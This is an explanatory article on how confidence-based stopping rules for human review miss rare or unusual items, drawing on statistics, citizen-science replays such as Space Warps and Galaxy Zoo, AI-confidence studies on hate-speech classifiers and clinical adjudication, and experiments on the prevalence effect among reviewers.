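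Confidence can be correct on average while many rare items are missed, because the average also covers the common items. De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who wrote in 1957 that a Bayesian's decisions will "not, on average, be in error" if the stopping rule is ignored. They point out that Lindley's average is taken over the prior. In the invented case, harmful posts make up one tenth of that average. A quarter of all harmful posts are closed as acceptable, each with a stated confidence of at least 97.3% in the wrong answer, but the many correct closures of acceptable posts balance these errors in the average.

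De Heide and Grünwald show the same effect by simulation. In one example, a researcher tests whether a new fertiliser changes the average height of wheat from 1 metre, and stops once the posterior odds reach 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. When the simulation drew the true effect from the prior in every run, the stated odds matched the actual odds, with or without early stopping. They then fixed the average height with the new fertiliser at 1.3 metres. With a fixed sample of ten observations, the stated odds were slightly off. With early stopping, the stated odds were on average significantly higher than the actual odds. Other plausible fixed heights gave similar results.

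The paper calls the property that still holds *prior calibration* and the one that fails *strong calibration*. It argues that strong calibration matters to anyone who chooses a prior partly for convenience, which by its account includes most Bayesians in practice. A base rate measured over a whole platform is such a prior, because it may describe the mixture well without describing any of its parts.

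Suppose half of the posts are in a language where 2% are harmful, and half are in one where 18% are. The overall base rate is still 10%. After one "acceptable" vote, the rule gives every post 97.3% confidence in "acceptable", which is correct for the two languages combined. But among posts with that one vote, 99.5% are acceptable in the safer language and only 94.8% in the riskier one, which is below the threshold. If the rule had used the right base rate for the riskier language, it would have kept those posts open.

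### More than two answers

Reviewers often choose among more than two categories, and a low prior then does not always mean many misses. If ten categories are equally common, each has a prior of 10%, and a rule that stops at exactly 95% confidence misses 5% of each category, because all ten are in the same position. With two answers, the same 10% prior led to a miss rate of 47%, because the other answer started at 90%, close to the 95% at which review stops.

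*Stopping Criterion Design for Recursive Bayesian Classification* (Koçanaoğulları, Akcakaya and Erdoğmuş, 2020) analyses the geometry of confidence thresholds in a system that lets people type with brain signals. Letters flash on a screen, electrodes on the scalp pick up a response when the intended letter appears, and the software updates the probability of every letter until one passes a threshold. With three possible answers, the probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty in one answer. The threshold marks off a small region at each corner, and the system stops when the point enters one of them. If the prior ranks the true answer among the least likely, the point starts far from that answer's corner and needs many rounds of evidence to get there.

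The simulations show when a low starting probability delays stopping and when it reduces accuracy. In one, the true answer started at a probability of 10%, the other answers shared the remaining 90%, and the threshold for stopping was 85%. Only 5% of runs had stopped by round 10, 48% by round 14 and 81% by round 17. Of the runs that had stopped, 99% to 100% had the right answer. The low starting probability therefore delayed stopping considerably but barely reduced accuracy, because no wrong answer started near the threshold.

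Another simulation, with ten categories and a threshold of 75%, started one wrong answer at 52%. Only 3% of runs had stopped by the second round, and 29% of those had the right answer. By the ninth round, 86% had stopped, and 98% of all answers given by then were right. The errors were concentrated in the runs that stopped first, as they are in the invented case, where most missed posts close after one vote. Accuracy recovered because the wrong answer still needed evidence to get from 52% to 75%. A common class that starts at 90% needs much less evidence to reach a limit of 95%.

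The paper's typing results, which come from models fitted to users' brain recordings, show the opposite effect on speed. The user wanted to type "O" after "IT", but "O" was not the language model's first choice. With an 85% threshold and all symbols equally probable at the start, the system took an average of 18.07 rounds per letter and was right 94% of the time. With a prior from the language model, it took 15.68 rounds and was right 90% of the time.

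The informative prior thus made typing faster but less accurate, as one would expect if other letters started out more probable than the target. But the test does not isolate the effect of a low prior on speed, because it changed the probabilities of all the letters at once. The paper also describes the target both as much less probable than under equal priors and as one of the likely letters. Only the simulation with a fixed 10% prior supports the claim that a low prior makes the true answer take longer to reach.

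### Unusual items and noisier reviews

An unusual item can be missed even if its class is common, because each review of it provides less evidence. The outcome depends on whether the stopping rule accounts for this.

Suppose that reviewers are right only 55% of the time on one unusual kind of post, that 10% of these posts are harmful, and that the stopping rule uses both figures. The rule then closes a post as acceptable after a lead of four votes, but as harmful only after a lead of 26. Harmful posts of this kind would need an average of 126 reviews each, and the rule would still close 45% of them as acceptable.

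No organisation is likely to pay for that many reviews, so most of these cases will reach the cap. With a cap of seven, even seven "harmful" votes in a row raise the probability that the post is harmful to only 31%. If the organisation accepts the more probable answer at the cap, it will therefore label every unusual harmful post acceptable.

If the rule instead assumes the usual 80% accuracy, it closes these posts quickly and with false confidence. Out of 1,000 unusual posts, it passes 71 harmful ones as acceptable (71% of the harmful posts) and labels 116 acceptable ones as harmful (13% of the acceptable posts). Acceptable posts therefore account for more of the errors, which never happens with ordinary posts under this rule. The stated confidence for unusual posts closed as harmful is 96.6%, but only 20% of them are harmful.

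Noise can also differ between groups of people. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) studies an employer who gives job candidates one test after another. The employer hires a candidate once the probability that they are skilled rises above an upper limit, and rejects them once it falls below a lower one. The lower limit is the prior, because a candidate who looks worse than average is less promising than the next person in the queue. A candidate who fails the first test is therefore rejected immediately.

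In the model, two groups contain the same share of skilled people, but the tests are noisier for one group. The employer knows how noisy the tests are and adjusts for it. Even so, skilled candidates from the noisier group are more likely to fail the first test, and they must pass more tests to be hired because each pass is weaker evidence of skill.

Suppose half of all candidates are skilled and the employer hires at 95% confidence. The employer rejects 11% of skilled candidates if tests are wrong 10% of the time, and 42% if they are wrong 30% of the time.

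Cohen and colleagues suggest lowering the rejection limit for the noisier group in proportion to the ratio of the two test error rates. In the example, this lowers the limit from 50% to 16.7%. The share of skilled candidates in that group who are rejected then falls from 42% to 18%, but not all the way to 11%, because tests come in whole numbers. The group's average number of tests per candidate rises from 3.5 to 6.0. According to Cohen and colleagues, no policy can give both groups the same acceptance standard, the same expected number of tests and the same miss rate.

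Review of AI outputs differs from hiring because a platform has to decide about every post, while an employer can replace a doubtful candidate with a new one. But a platform faces the same choice if its reviewers are less accurate on some posts, such as those in a dialect that few of them speak. To reach equal confidence on every post, the platform would need more reviews of posts in that dialect, and it could still miss more of the harmful ones.

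### The objection that the rule is optimal

One could object that this is not bias, since the probabilities are correct and the rule uses the reviewers' time well. Most posts that look acceptable after one vote are acceptable, so reviewing one again will seldom change the outcome. On this view, missing some posts is justified because catching them would require reviewing hundreds of harmless ones again.

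Solid theory supports the objection. In *When should one stop the most exciting game?*, Campbell and Engelund (2026) model someone who watches the probability of an outcome change over time, as in a prediction market, and must decide when to stop and declare a result. The best rule minimises the cost of watching plus the expected loss from a wrong declaration. If the cost of watching is constant and there is no deadline, the best rule is to continue while the probability lies between two constant limits. If that cost varies over time, the limits can move closer together, further apart or back and forth.

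The 95% rule has two constant limits. In the invented case, if a miss and a false alarm carry the same loss, equivalent to between about 27 and 73 reviews, no other rule has a lower total loss. So the objection is right that unequal miss rates do not prove that a rule is badly designed.

However, the result depends on the assumption that both errors carry the same loss. Campbell and Engelund's framework assigns a separate loss to each kind of wrong declaration, and the two can differ. Suppose that the loss from a false alarm equals that of 50 reviews. Once the loss from a miss exceeds that of about 90 reviews, less than twice the loss from a false alarm, waiting until "acceptable" leads by two votes gives a lower total loss. This raises the average from 1.9 to 3.6 reviews per post and reduces the misses from 25 to 6 per 1,000 posts. Most organisations that screen for cancers or violent threats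 would consider a miss at least twice as bad as a false alarm, so for them a single threshold for both answers is a mistake under the same theory that the objection relies on.

The other reply is about fairness to each class and does not depend on costs. Under the 95% rule, a harmful post is 85 times as likely as an acceptable one to be mislabeled. Cohen and colleagues refer to equality of opportunity, a principle that requires equal miss rates across groups. Extending this principle to classes would mean giving harmful and acceptable posts the same chance of a correct label.

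Starting every post at 50%, whatever the base rate, would achieve this in the invented case. The rule would then mislabel 1.5% of each class and need 4.8 reviews per post. But the stated confidence would no longer be correct. Only 88% of the posts closed as harmful would be harmful, so about one removal in eight would be a mistake. An author whose post was wrongly removed could reasonably complain that the platform had acted on less than 95% confidence.

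The argument for treating classes fairly is weaker when the items are posts than when they are people. A post isn't owed a correct label. Missing a harmful post affects the people it targets, while flagging an acceptable one affects the person who wrote it. In cancer screening, each item is a patient's scan, and it doesn't help a patient with a missed cancer that 97% of the people who received the same answer were healthy.

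## Replays of recorded votes and tests of AI confidence

The calculations so far assume that reviewers' accuracy is known and that their errors are independent. A replay tests a stopping rule on real votes instead. Researchers take items that many people have already judged, feed the votes to the rule one at a time, and discard any that remain when the rule stops. They then compare the early answer with the answer from all the votes.

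Replaying recorded votes shows how many reviews the stopping rule would have saved and how often it would have agreed with the full vote. It doesn't show how often the rule was right unless the correct answers are known from another source. Suppose only four reviewers in ten recognise a certain coded threat as harmful. The majority of an 11-person panel will then call it acceptable about three times in four. If the rule accepts the threat after one mistaken vote, the replay will usually count that as a success because the full panel made the same mistake.

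High overall agreement can also hide misses in a rare class, just as high overall accuracy does in the invented case.

### How SWAP weighs each volunteer's vote

Some of the best-documented tests come from astronomy, where volunteers classify images online. The Space Warps project asked them to find gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or clusters massive enough to bend the light of a more distant object into arcs or multiple images. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's first search, in which about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of about 430,000 overlapping image tiles. The stopping rule was part of an algorithm called the Space Warps Analysis Pipeline (SWAP).

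SWAP first measures how accurately each volunteer classifies images, using training images with known answers that the project mixed into the stream. Some contained a simulated lens, and others, called "duds", were survey images in which experts had found no lens. Training images made up two in five of the first images a volunteer saw and one in ten later on, and the site immediately told volunteers whether they had classified each one correctly.

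The software uses these answers to estimate how often a volunteer marks a lens when there is one and how often the volunteer passes over an image without one. These two rates and the matching error rates form a two-by-two table called the volunteer's *confusion matrix*. The two estimated rates start at 50%, which gives a new volunteer's votes no weight.

Suppose a volunteer has marked 90% of the simulated lenses and correctly passed over 80% of the duds. A "lens" vote from this volunteer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a "no lens" vote has a ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. After each vote on a survey image, SWAP multiplies the odds that the image contains a lens by the ratio for that volunteer and that answer. Even someone who is always wrong provides useful evidence, because SWAP uses their past accuracy to count each vote as evidence for the opposite answer.

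Each image started at a probability of 2 in 10,000, based on a rough estimate of how many lenses the survey should contain. The project retired an image (stopped showing it to volunteers) once its probability fell below 1 in 10 million. An image whose probability rose above 95% became a candidate for a second, more careful stage of review. With volunteers like the one above, four "no lens" votes in a row would retire an image, and eight "lens" votes in a row would make it a candidate. In practice, images typically needed about ten votes to reach either limit.

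SWAP, which learns each volunteer's accuracy, found over 90% of the simulated lenses in the first stage. Marshall and colleagues also ran the analysis with every volunteer's accuracy fixed at 75%, so that all votes counted equally, and that version never found as many as 80%.

### What the thresholds imply for missed lenses

If Space Warps had used a 95% threshold for both answers, it would have found nothing. Every image started with 99.98% confidence in "no lens" and would have closed before anyone saw it. The project instead set the lower limit 2,000 times below the prior. With *p* = 0.0002, *U* = 0.95 and *L* = 0.0000001, the miss-rate formula derived earlier gives

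0.0000001 × 0.9498 / (0.0002 × 0.9499999) = 0.0005

so the rule should miss one lens in 2,000. The survey probably contained about 90 lenses, so it should most likely have lost none. The actual losses in the first stage were far higher.

| Group of lenses | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Implied by the prior and thresholds | 0.05% |
| Simulated lenses | 6% |
| Known lenses from the ArcFinder search | about 20% |
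| Known lenses from the RingFinder search | about 45% |
| All 59 known lenses | about 35% |

The figure for simulated lenses comes from Marshall and colleagues. They left out simulated lenses that would be hard to see, and they expected volunteers to find fewer of the real ones. Among the simulated lenses, volunteers found lensed quasars most often and lensed galaxies least often, probably because a lensed galaxy's light is hard to separate from that of the galaxy in front.

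More, Verma and colleagues (2015) report the figures for real lenses in *Space Warps*, the companion paper on the results. They checked the search against 59 confirmed or very promising lenses that two computer programs, ArcFinder and RingFinder, had found in the same survey. In the first stage, volunteers missed 20 of them, mostly those with faint arcs or small separations between the images.

The thresholds can't explain a gap between 0.05% and 35%. A likelier cause is SWAP's assumption that a volunteer is equally good at spotting every lens, bright or faint. Suppose the volunteer in the example marks only 20% of faint lenses. This person then votes "no lens" on 80% of faint lenses and 80% of images with no lens, so the vote is no evidence either way about a faint lens. SWAP still divides the odds by eight after each such vote, which overstates the evidence against faint lenses, the unusual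 items within a rare class.

The stated probabilities were badly wrong for these images. If every image that failed to become a candidate had ended at a probability of 1 in 10 million, those images should have contained about 0.04 lenses in total, but they contained at least 20. Some of the 20 may not have reached that lower limit, because the first stage also ended for images that had about ten votes and had reached neither limit. High probabilities were also overstated, as Marshall and colleagues estimated that only 15% of the images given a probability above 95% contained a lens.

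The comparison with known lenses is somewhat unfair to the volunteers, because RingFinder subtracts the light of the foreground galaxy before it looks for arcs, and the volunteers never saw images processed this way. But More and colleagues judged that only about half of the 15 RingFinder lenses the volunteers missed were hard to see, and that they should have been able to spot the rest. The volunteers also found 59 new candidates that the two programs had missed, 29 of them promising, but nobody knows how many lenses both the volunteers and the programs missed.

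More and colleagues calculate that counting only the votes of expert volunteers would have raised the share of known lenses found from 65% to 80%, but also increased false alarms. If most of the misses came from votes that carried less evidence than SWAP assumed, this change would have recovered many more lenses than a stricter threshold could.

A later search with the same algorithm added a minimum number of votes. According to *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (2020), the search retired an image once the probability was below 1 in 100,000 and at least four people had voted, and it retired every image after 30 votes. The minimum prevents one or two highly rated volunteers from retiring an image alone. It gives less protection to a lens that most people overlook, because four voters can easily all miss it.

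### The Galaxy Zoo replays

SWAP ran live in Space Warps, but its best-known replay used votes from Galaxy Zoo 2, where volunteers had said whether galaxies were smooth or showed features such as a disk. The original project collected a median of 44 classifications for each of 285,962 galaxies. Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) fed the first 92 days of votes to SWAP in *Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks*. Each galaxy started with a 50% probability of being featured, and the rule retired it as "featured" if that probability reached 99% or as "not featured" if it fell to 0.4%.

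Galaxy Zoo 2 had no training images. Beck and colleagues therefore asked experts to label 3,496 of the galaxies and used the volunteers' votes on these to estimate each person's accuracy. They processed those votes first, so the replay doesn't follow the order in which the votes were cast.

SWAP retired 226,124 galaxies using 92 days of votes. Beck and colleagues treat 30 votes as enough to finish a galaxy, and the original project had collected that many on about 48,000 galaxies in the same period. The study is known for this roughly fivefold speed-up. SWAP's answer matched the majority of the full vote for 95.7% of the galaxies it retired.

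The saving in effort depends on the comparison. *Modeling with the Crowd* (Dickinson, Fortson and colleagues, 2019) puts it at sevenfold, but Galaxy Zoo 2 needed many of its votes for more detailed questions that the replay left out. Beck and colleagues make a fairer comparison, based only on the question that was replayed. They find that a fixed panel would need 35 votes per galaxy to reproduce 95% of the answers, about three and a half times as many as SWAP used. A fixed panel of ten, which uses about as many votes as SWAP, agrees with the full vote less than 90% of the time.

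Most of the galaxies that SWAP left open were ones that about 60% of volunteers called smooth. For some of them, the rule had used all 30 to 40 recorded votes without reaching a limit. The replay used only recorded votes, so it can't show what further votes would have done.

SWAP found 99% of the galaxies that were featured according to the full vote, but 13% of those it labelled featured had a "not featured" majority. The miss rate of 1% is close to the 0.7% that the formula implies for these thresholds if about 35% of galaxies are featured. SWAP came much closer to its theoretical miss rate here than in the lens search. The result is weak evidence of how SWAP would perform on a class that makes up 1% of the items, because featured galaxies are common and Galaxy Zoo 2 had selected the brightest and largest galaxies, which are the easiest to judge by eye.

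In the same replay, Beck and colleagues trained a computer classifier on the galaxies that SWAP had already labelled, then let it retire others. The combined system finished 210,803 galaxies in 32 days of votes, but the share of featured galaxies that it found fell from 99% to 94%. The classifier also labelled 7,060 galaxies as featured that most volunteers had called smooth. The researchers looked at several hundred of these apparent false alarms and judged that most did have features, so the full vote was probably wrong about them. Many were disks without spiral arms or strong bars.

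For 45% of the 7,060 galaxies, at most 35% of the votes were against "smooth". In the replay, a stopping rule would have scored a success for closing such a galaxy early as smooth and an error for keeping it open until an expert saw it.

### Cancelling reviews that would dissent

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of saving reviews further by cancelling those likely to disagree with the majority. The study used over a million answers that a professional labelling platform had collected about figures in street images. For each image, between 5 and 12 annotators answered each of six questions, such as whether the figure was a human being, or a statue or mannequin.

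The study treats the majority answer as correct and calls any other response, including "can't solve", a "minority report". About 4% of responses fell into this category.

In the replay, the platform collects every review for the first 36 hours. A statistical model then estimates how likely each planned review is to end up in the minority, based on the annotator's record, the question and how much people have disagreed about the image. The rule cancels a review when this risk is high, at least three people have already answered, and fewer than 20% of them dissented. With three or four answers, a single dissent therefore keeps the question open. The model is refitted every hour.

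At its most aggressive setting, the rule cancelled 35% of reviews, saving about 92 hours of work, and left over 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Cancelling the same number of reviews at random changed more labels, so the model is better than chance at identifying reviews that would not have changed the majority label.

The data contained 196,446 questions, so up to 196 labels could change without the figure falling below 99.9%. The figure pools all six questions, and some of the answers, such as "yes, this is a mannequin", may be rare. A class with 200 members could lose almost all of them and barely affect the pooled figure. Ruling this out would require the share of labels kept for each question and answer.

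Even a perfect score would not show what happens when the dissenter is right, which can occur in two ways. In the first, the first few reviewers are wrong but the eventual majority would have been right. If 60% of reviewers recognise a mannequin, the first three will all miss it 6% of the time. The rule can then cancel later reviews that would have corrected them. The replay counts any resulting change in the label as an error.

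In the second case, most reviewers are wrong. If only 40% of reviewers recognise the mannequin, the first three will all miss it 22% of the time, and the full vote will usually miss it as well. In the replay, the rule then appears to have preserved the label with fewer votes. The label is wrong either way, but stopping early leaves fewer dissenting votes on record that might prompt someone to check it.

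The model can also learn to cancel the reviews of the people who are best at rare cases. Suppose one reviewer catches a kind of coded threat that colleagues miss, and such posts make up 4% of the stream. Each correct answer counts as a dissent, which raises this reviewer's dissent rate from the average of 4% to about 8%. SWAP would instead give this person's votes more weight if its training images included such threats, because it compares volunteers' answers with known ones.

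Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a dissenting answer can contain useful information, but they argue that a platform would use the majority label anyway and that their aim is to reproduce it for less money. This is reasonable if reviewers are right more often than not on every item, as their mathematical analysis assumes. On items where reviewers are wrong more often than right, extra reviews make a wrong majority more likely, so the full vote is a poor standard for judging any stopping rule.

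A reviewer's disagreement can be valuable even when it doesn't change the label. Space Warps had a forum where volunteers could discuss images, and More and colleagues suggest that it may contain interesting candidates that the voting had rejected. When a stopping rule cancels a review, there is no record of whether that reviewer would have disagreed.

The replay also assumes that people would have given the same answers under the new rule, which only a live trial could test. At the 35% setting, 68 of 87 annotators would have lost some work, and nine would have lost more than half. The researchers had found that the risk of dissent varied with how long someone had been working without a break, but they left this out of the pruning model because cancelled reviews would have changed session lengths.

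### When the AI's score is wrong

A stopping rule also depends on its starting probability, or prior. Beck and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the replay with priors of 20%, 35% and 80% instead of 50%. Of the galaxies retired in every run, 6% did not get the same label each time. The prior of 35%, which matched the actual share of featured galaxies, worked best, and 80% worked worst. The effects were modest because the thresholds were strict enough to require several votes whichever prior was used.

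*A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (Wright, Lintott and colleagues, 2017) describes Supernova Hunters, a project that searches for exploding stars. A neural network scores each possible detection and discards those below a cut-off. Volunteers see only the rest, and at least seven of them vote on each one.

The team chose the cut-off from a test on older, labelled images. In that test, a strict setting that let through only 1% of false detections would have lost about 21% of the real ones. They chose a looser setting, which they expected to lose about 5%. In the first live data, a cut-off that let through only 1% of false detections would have lost 60% of the real ones. Combining the score with the volunteers' votes still separated real from false detections better than any cut-off on either alone.

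In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) show that the way an AI is trained can affect how confident it is when it makes mistakes. They trained small classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. One set learned from 3,800 comments labelled by people, and the others from about 25,000 labelled by a large language model, either GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5. They tested all the classifiers on comments that several people had labelled.

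The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were better overall in three of four comparisons, and their labels cost about a tenth as much. But the classifiers trained on language-model labels were more confident when they were wrong. The table shows what would happen if people reviewed only comments on which the classifier's confidence was 90% or less.

| Source of training labels | Share of errors above 90% confidence | Errors that people would see, out of 100 |
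|---|---|---|
| People | 2–14% | 86–98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11–30% | 70–89 |
| Qwen3.5 | 21–39% | 61–79 |

If the AI's confidence score sets the prior in a sequential stopping rule, an item that the AI gets wrong with high confidence starts close to the limit for the wrong answer or already past it.

One comment in the study combined a well-known phrase about accepting people as they are, the word *Leitkultur* (a political term that implies cultural assimilation), and an emoji that signalled sarcasm. The sarcasm could be aimed at either idea. Classifiers from all three training sources gave the same wrong reading, with confidence between 88% and 94%. Confidence therefore did not help identify this unusual item, even when the training labels came from people.

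The comparison shows that a confidence cut-off chosen for one classifier can let through several times as large a share of another's errors. But the classifiers trained on language-model labels had over six times as many examples, which could itself make them more confident. A larger share of confident errors also doesn't prove that confidence is poorly calibrated, since that depends on how many correct answers were equally confident. About two-thirds of the errors were false alarms, so the figures don't show how many hostile comments would escape review.

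### Confidence built from past corrections

Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, got a more encouraging result with a different kind of confidence. In cancer research, a line of therapy is a numbered stage of a patient's treatment. Medical records list drugs and dates, but often don't show whether a change of drugs began a new line. The researchers had GPT-5-mini decide this for 780 treatment changes in 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had already judged all these cases, so the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing which patients to review.

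The method bases confidence on how often clinicians have overturned similar decisions by the model. It first groups treatment changes by pattern, such as adding a drug or repeating an earlier combination. If clinicians have judged *n* changes with the same pattern and called *a* of them a new line, it calculates

*r* = (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The initial estimate of the chance that the model is wrong, *π*, is 1 − *r* if the model says "new line" and *r* if it says "same line". The method then looks at decisions of the same type on the same pattern. If clinicians have overturned *e* out of *m* of these, the estimated chance of error becomes

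(*e* + 4*π*)/(*m* + 4)

Suppose clinicians have judged 100 changes with a common pattern and called 99 of them a new line, while the model said "new line" every time. The estimated error is then about 1%, so confidence is 99%. For a contested pattern, suppose clinicians called five of ten changes a new line and overturned two of the model's four "same line" decisions. The estimated error is 50%. A pattern that no clinician has judged also gets an estimated error of 50%, so rare patterns start with low confidence.

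The confidence for a patient is the product of the values for all of that patient's treatment changes. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest confidence first, seven at a time, and the method recalculates after each round. In the simulation, review continued until only 5% of all patients had an unchecked error. The table gives the average for 100 random groups of 100 patients.

| How patients were chosen for review | Share reviewed to reach 5% remaining error |
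|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on past corrections | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The method works because the model's errors were concentrated in a few unusual patterns. Changes to or from high-dose chemotherapy with a stem-cell transplant made up 9% of changes but 34% of errors. Repeated treatments made up 6% of changes but 23% of errors. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of changes but only 5% of errors.

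The model's own confidence did not reflect this. It rated 96% of its decisions at 8 or more out of 10. The ratings were a poor guide because they hardly varied, so when the researchers multiplied them together for each patient, the patient's ranking depended mostly on how many treatment changes were on record. The ratings were not too high overall, since the multiplied ratings overestimated the number of errors.

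The two studies therefore differ mainly in how they measure confidence. Hakimi and colleagues used the probability that a classifier gave its own answer, without correcting it against human reviews of similar comments. Oni and colleagues used how often people had found the same kind of answer to be wrong. They also tested the model's own confidence on the same patients, and it performed much worse. Using past corrections suits the clinical task because treatment changes follow recognisable, recurring patterns. Sarcastic comments would be harder to sort into groups in which past corrections help predict whether the next answer is wrong.

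The 45% result also depends on knowing when the remaining error has reached 5%, which a real team would have to estimate. The method's own estimate was cautious and typically reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients, when the true remaining error was 2.1%. When the estimate used the model's stated confidence, it didn't reach 5% until they had reviewed 84%. Both figures are based on treating the clinicians' decisions as correct, so the simulation can't reveal mistakes that clinicians share.

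The method also does not protect a rare case that looks like a common one. Clinicians called 98% of all switches between treatments a new line, and the model was wrong on about 2% of them. But it was wrong on 7 of the 37 switches to a transplant, or 19%. If the method grouped all switches together, it would give those 37 about 98% confidence too. It could separate them only if the definition of a pattern included transplants, or if someone had noticed that they needed their own group.

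## Experiments on how reviewers treat rare cases

Unlike replays, experiments can show whether people vote differently when the rare class is rarer or when they see the AI's answer first. The results contradict two assumptions behind most of the calculations so far: that reviewers are equally accurate whatever the base rate, and that their mistakes are independent.

### People miss more targets when targets are rare

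People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, first demonstrated it in laboratory searches, with luggage checks and mammograms in mind. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. In some tasks, part of the effect occurs because people get so used to answering "no target" that they do so before they have finished looking.

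The other misses could occur because people become worse at telling targets from other items, or because they demand more evidence before reporting a target. In signal detection theory, the standard framework for such tasks, the ability to tell items apart is measured as *sensitivity* and the demand for evidence as the *criterion*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate near 50% and one of 30% or less. At the low base rate, the criterion moved towards "no target" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, which is probably overestimated because small studies reported the biggest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data.

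A stricter criterion for calling a post harmful changes how much evidence each vote provides. Reviewers who catch 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flag 20% of acceptable ones might catch 63% and wrongly flag 9% under a stricter criterion, even if they can tell the two apart equally well. A "harmful" vote should then multiply the odds that a post is harmful by 7 instead of 4, and an "acceptable" vote should multiply them by 0.40 instead of 0.25. A stopping rule that still assumes 80% accuracy therefore gives too much weight to the votes that close posts as acceptable. In effect, it counts the base rate twice, once in the prior and again through the reviewers' reluctance to report something rare.

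People are also more likely to miss the rarer kinds of item they are searching for. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A moderator who looks for harmful posts in general may catch the familiar kinds and miss an unusual one.

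### Feedback and expectations

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion moved about one standard deviation further when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested the effect of such feedback by showing images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals. Participants had to pick out *blasts*, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Half of the first 120 images in each session showed blasts, but only a fifth of the next 240 did, and nobody told the participants about the change. Both groups became more reluctant to report a blast once blasts were rare if they received feedback after every answer, but neither group changed significantly without it.

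The shift was smaller among the professionals. More practice did not seem to reduce it further, since people who read over 1,000 blood samples a year shifted their criterion about as much as those who read fewer than 500.

Novices who had the feedback session first were still reluctant at the start of the next session, when the feedback had stopped and half of the images again showed blasts. Their average criterion implies that they caught roughly 30% of the blasts at that point, compared with about 60% for novices who had not yet received any feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found the same carry-over.

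Without feedback, people may err in the opposite direction and report rare targets that aren't there. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had participants look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. When Ts were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed more of them. The 98 people without feedback did not miss more, but they reported more Ts that weren't there, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking some.

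Real screeners rarely get immediate feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of identity checks, notes that a human screener would be unnecessary if someone already knew the right answer. But many labelling platforms give immediate feedback on test items, as Space Warps did with its training images. Lyu and colleagues also cite several experiments in which people became more cautious without feedback, simply because they knew that targets were rare. Moderators who know that nearly all posts are acceptable are likely to do the same.

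### When more reviewers miss more

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied whether a group of reviewers corrects this bias. In Study 1, they reanalysed 96 students' judgments of 300 images of white blood cells that experts had already classified. One group of 39 students worked through blocks of images in which 25%, 50% or 75% were blasts. The other 57 saw some blocks with 50% blasts, then many blocks with either 10% or 90% blasts. The students knew the share in each block and received feedback only during practice.

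When blasts were rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. At a base rate of 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

The researchers simulated groups of different sizes by drawing one, three, five or seven judgments of each image at random and taking the majority answer. Larger groups made fewer misses and fewer false alarms in almost every condition. But the miss rate rose with group size when the base rate was 10%, and the false-alarm rate rose with group size when it was 90%.

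A calculation with three votes explains why. Suppose that every reviewer recognises a blast with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three reviewers are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). At a miss rate of 51.1%, *p* is 0.489, and

0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484

The three reviewers together therefore miss 51.6% of the blasts, slightly more than one reviewer alone, and seven would miss 52.4%. As in the replays, extra reviews make a wrong majority more likely when *p* is below one half.

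Epping and colleagues call this a special case because it gives every reviewer the same accuracy. It also treats all blasts as equally hard to recognise, and when they are not, the average miss rate can mislead. If 90% of reviewers recognise one half of the blasts and 8% recognise the other half, the average miss rate is 51% for a single reviewer and 50.5% for a three-person majority. The majority's miss rate is lower on the easy half (about 3% instead of 10%) but higher on the hard half (about 98% instead of 92%). More reviews could therefore lower an organisation's overall miss rate while reducing its chance of catching the unusual blasts.

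A stopping rule that collects more reviews when the result is uncertain is vulnerable to the same problem. The base rate in the invented example is also 10%, so suppose its reviewers miss 51.1% of harmful posts while the rule still assumes 80% accuracy. The first vote closes 51% of the harmful posts as acceptable. By the end, 82% have closed that way, because closing a post as harmful still takes a lead of four votes, and "harmful" votes no longer outnumber "acceptable" votes even on harmful posts. Raising the threshold to 99.9% hardly helps. The rule would collect an average of 27 reviews on each harmful post and still miss 69% of them.

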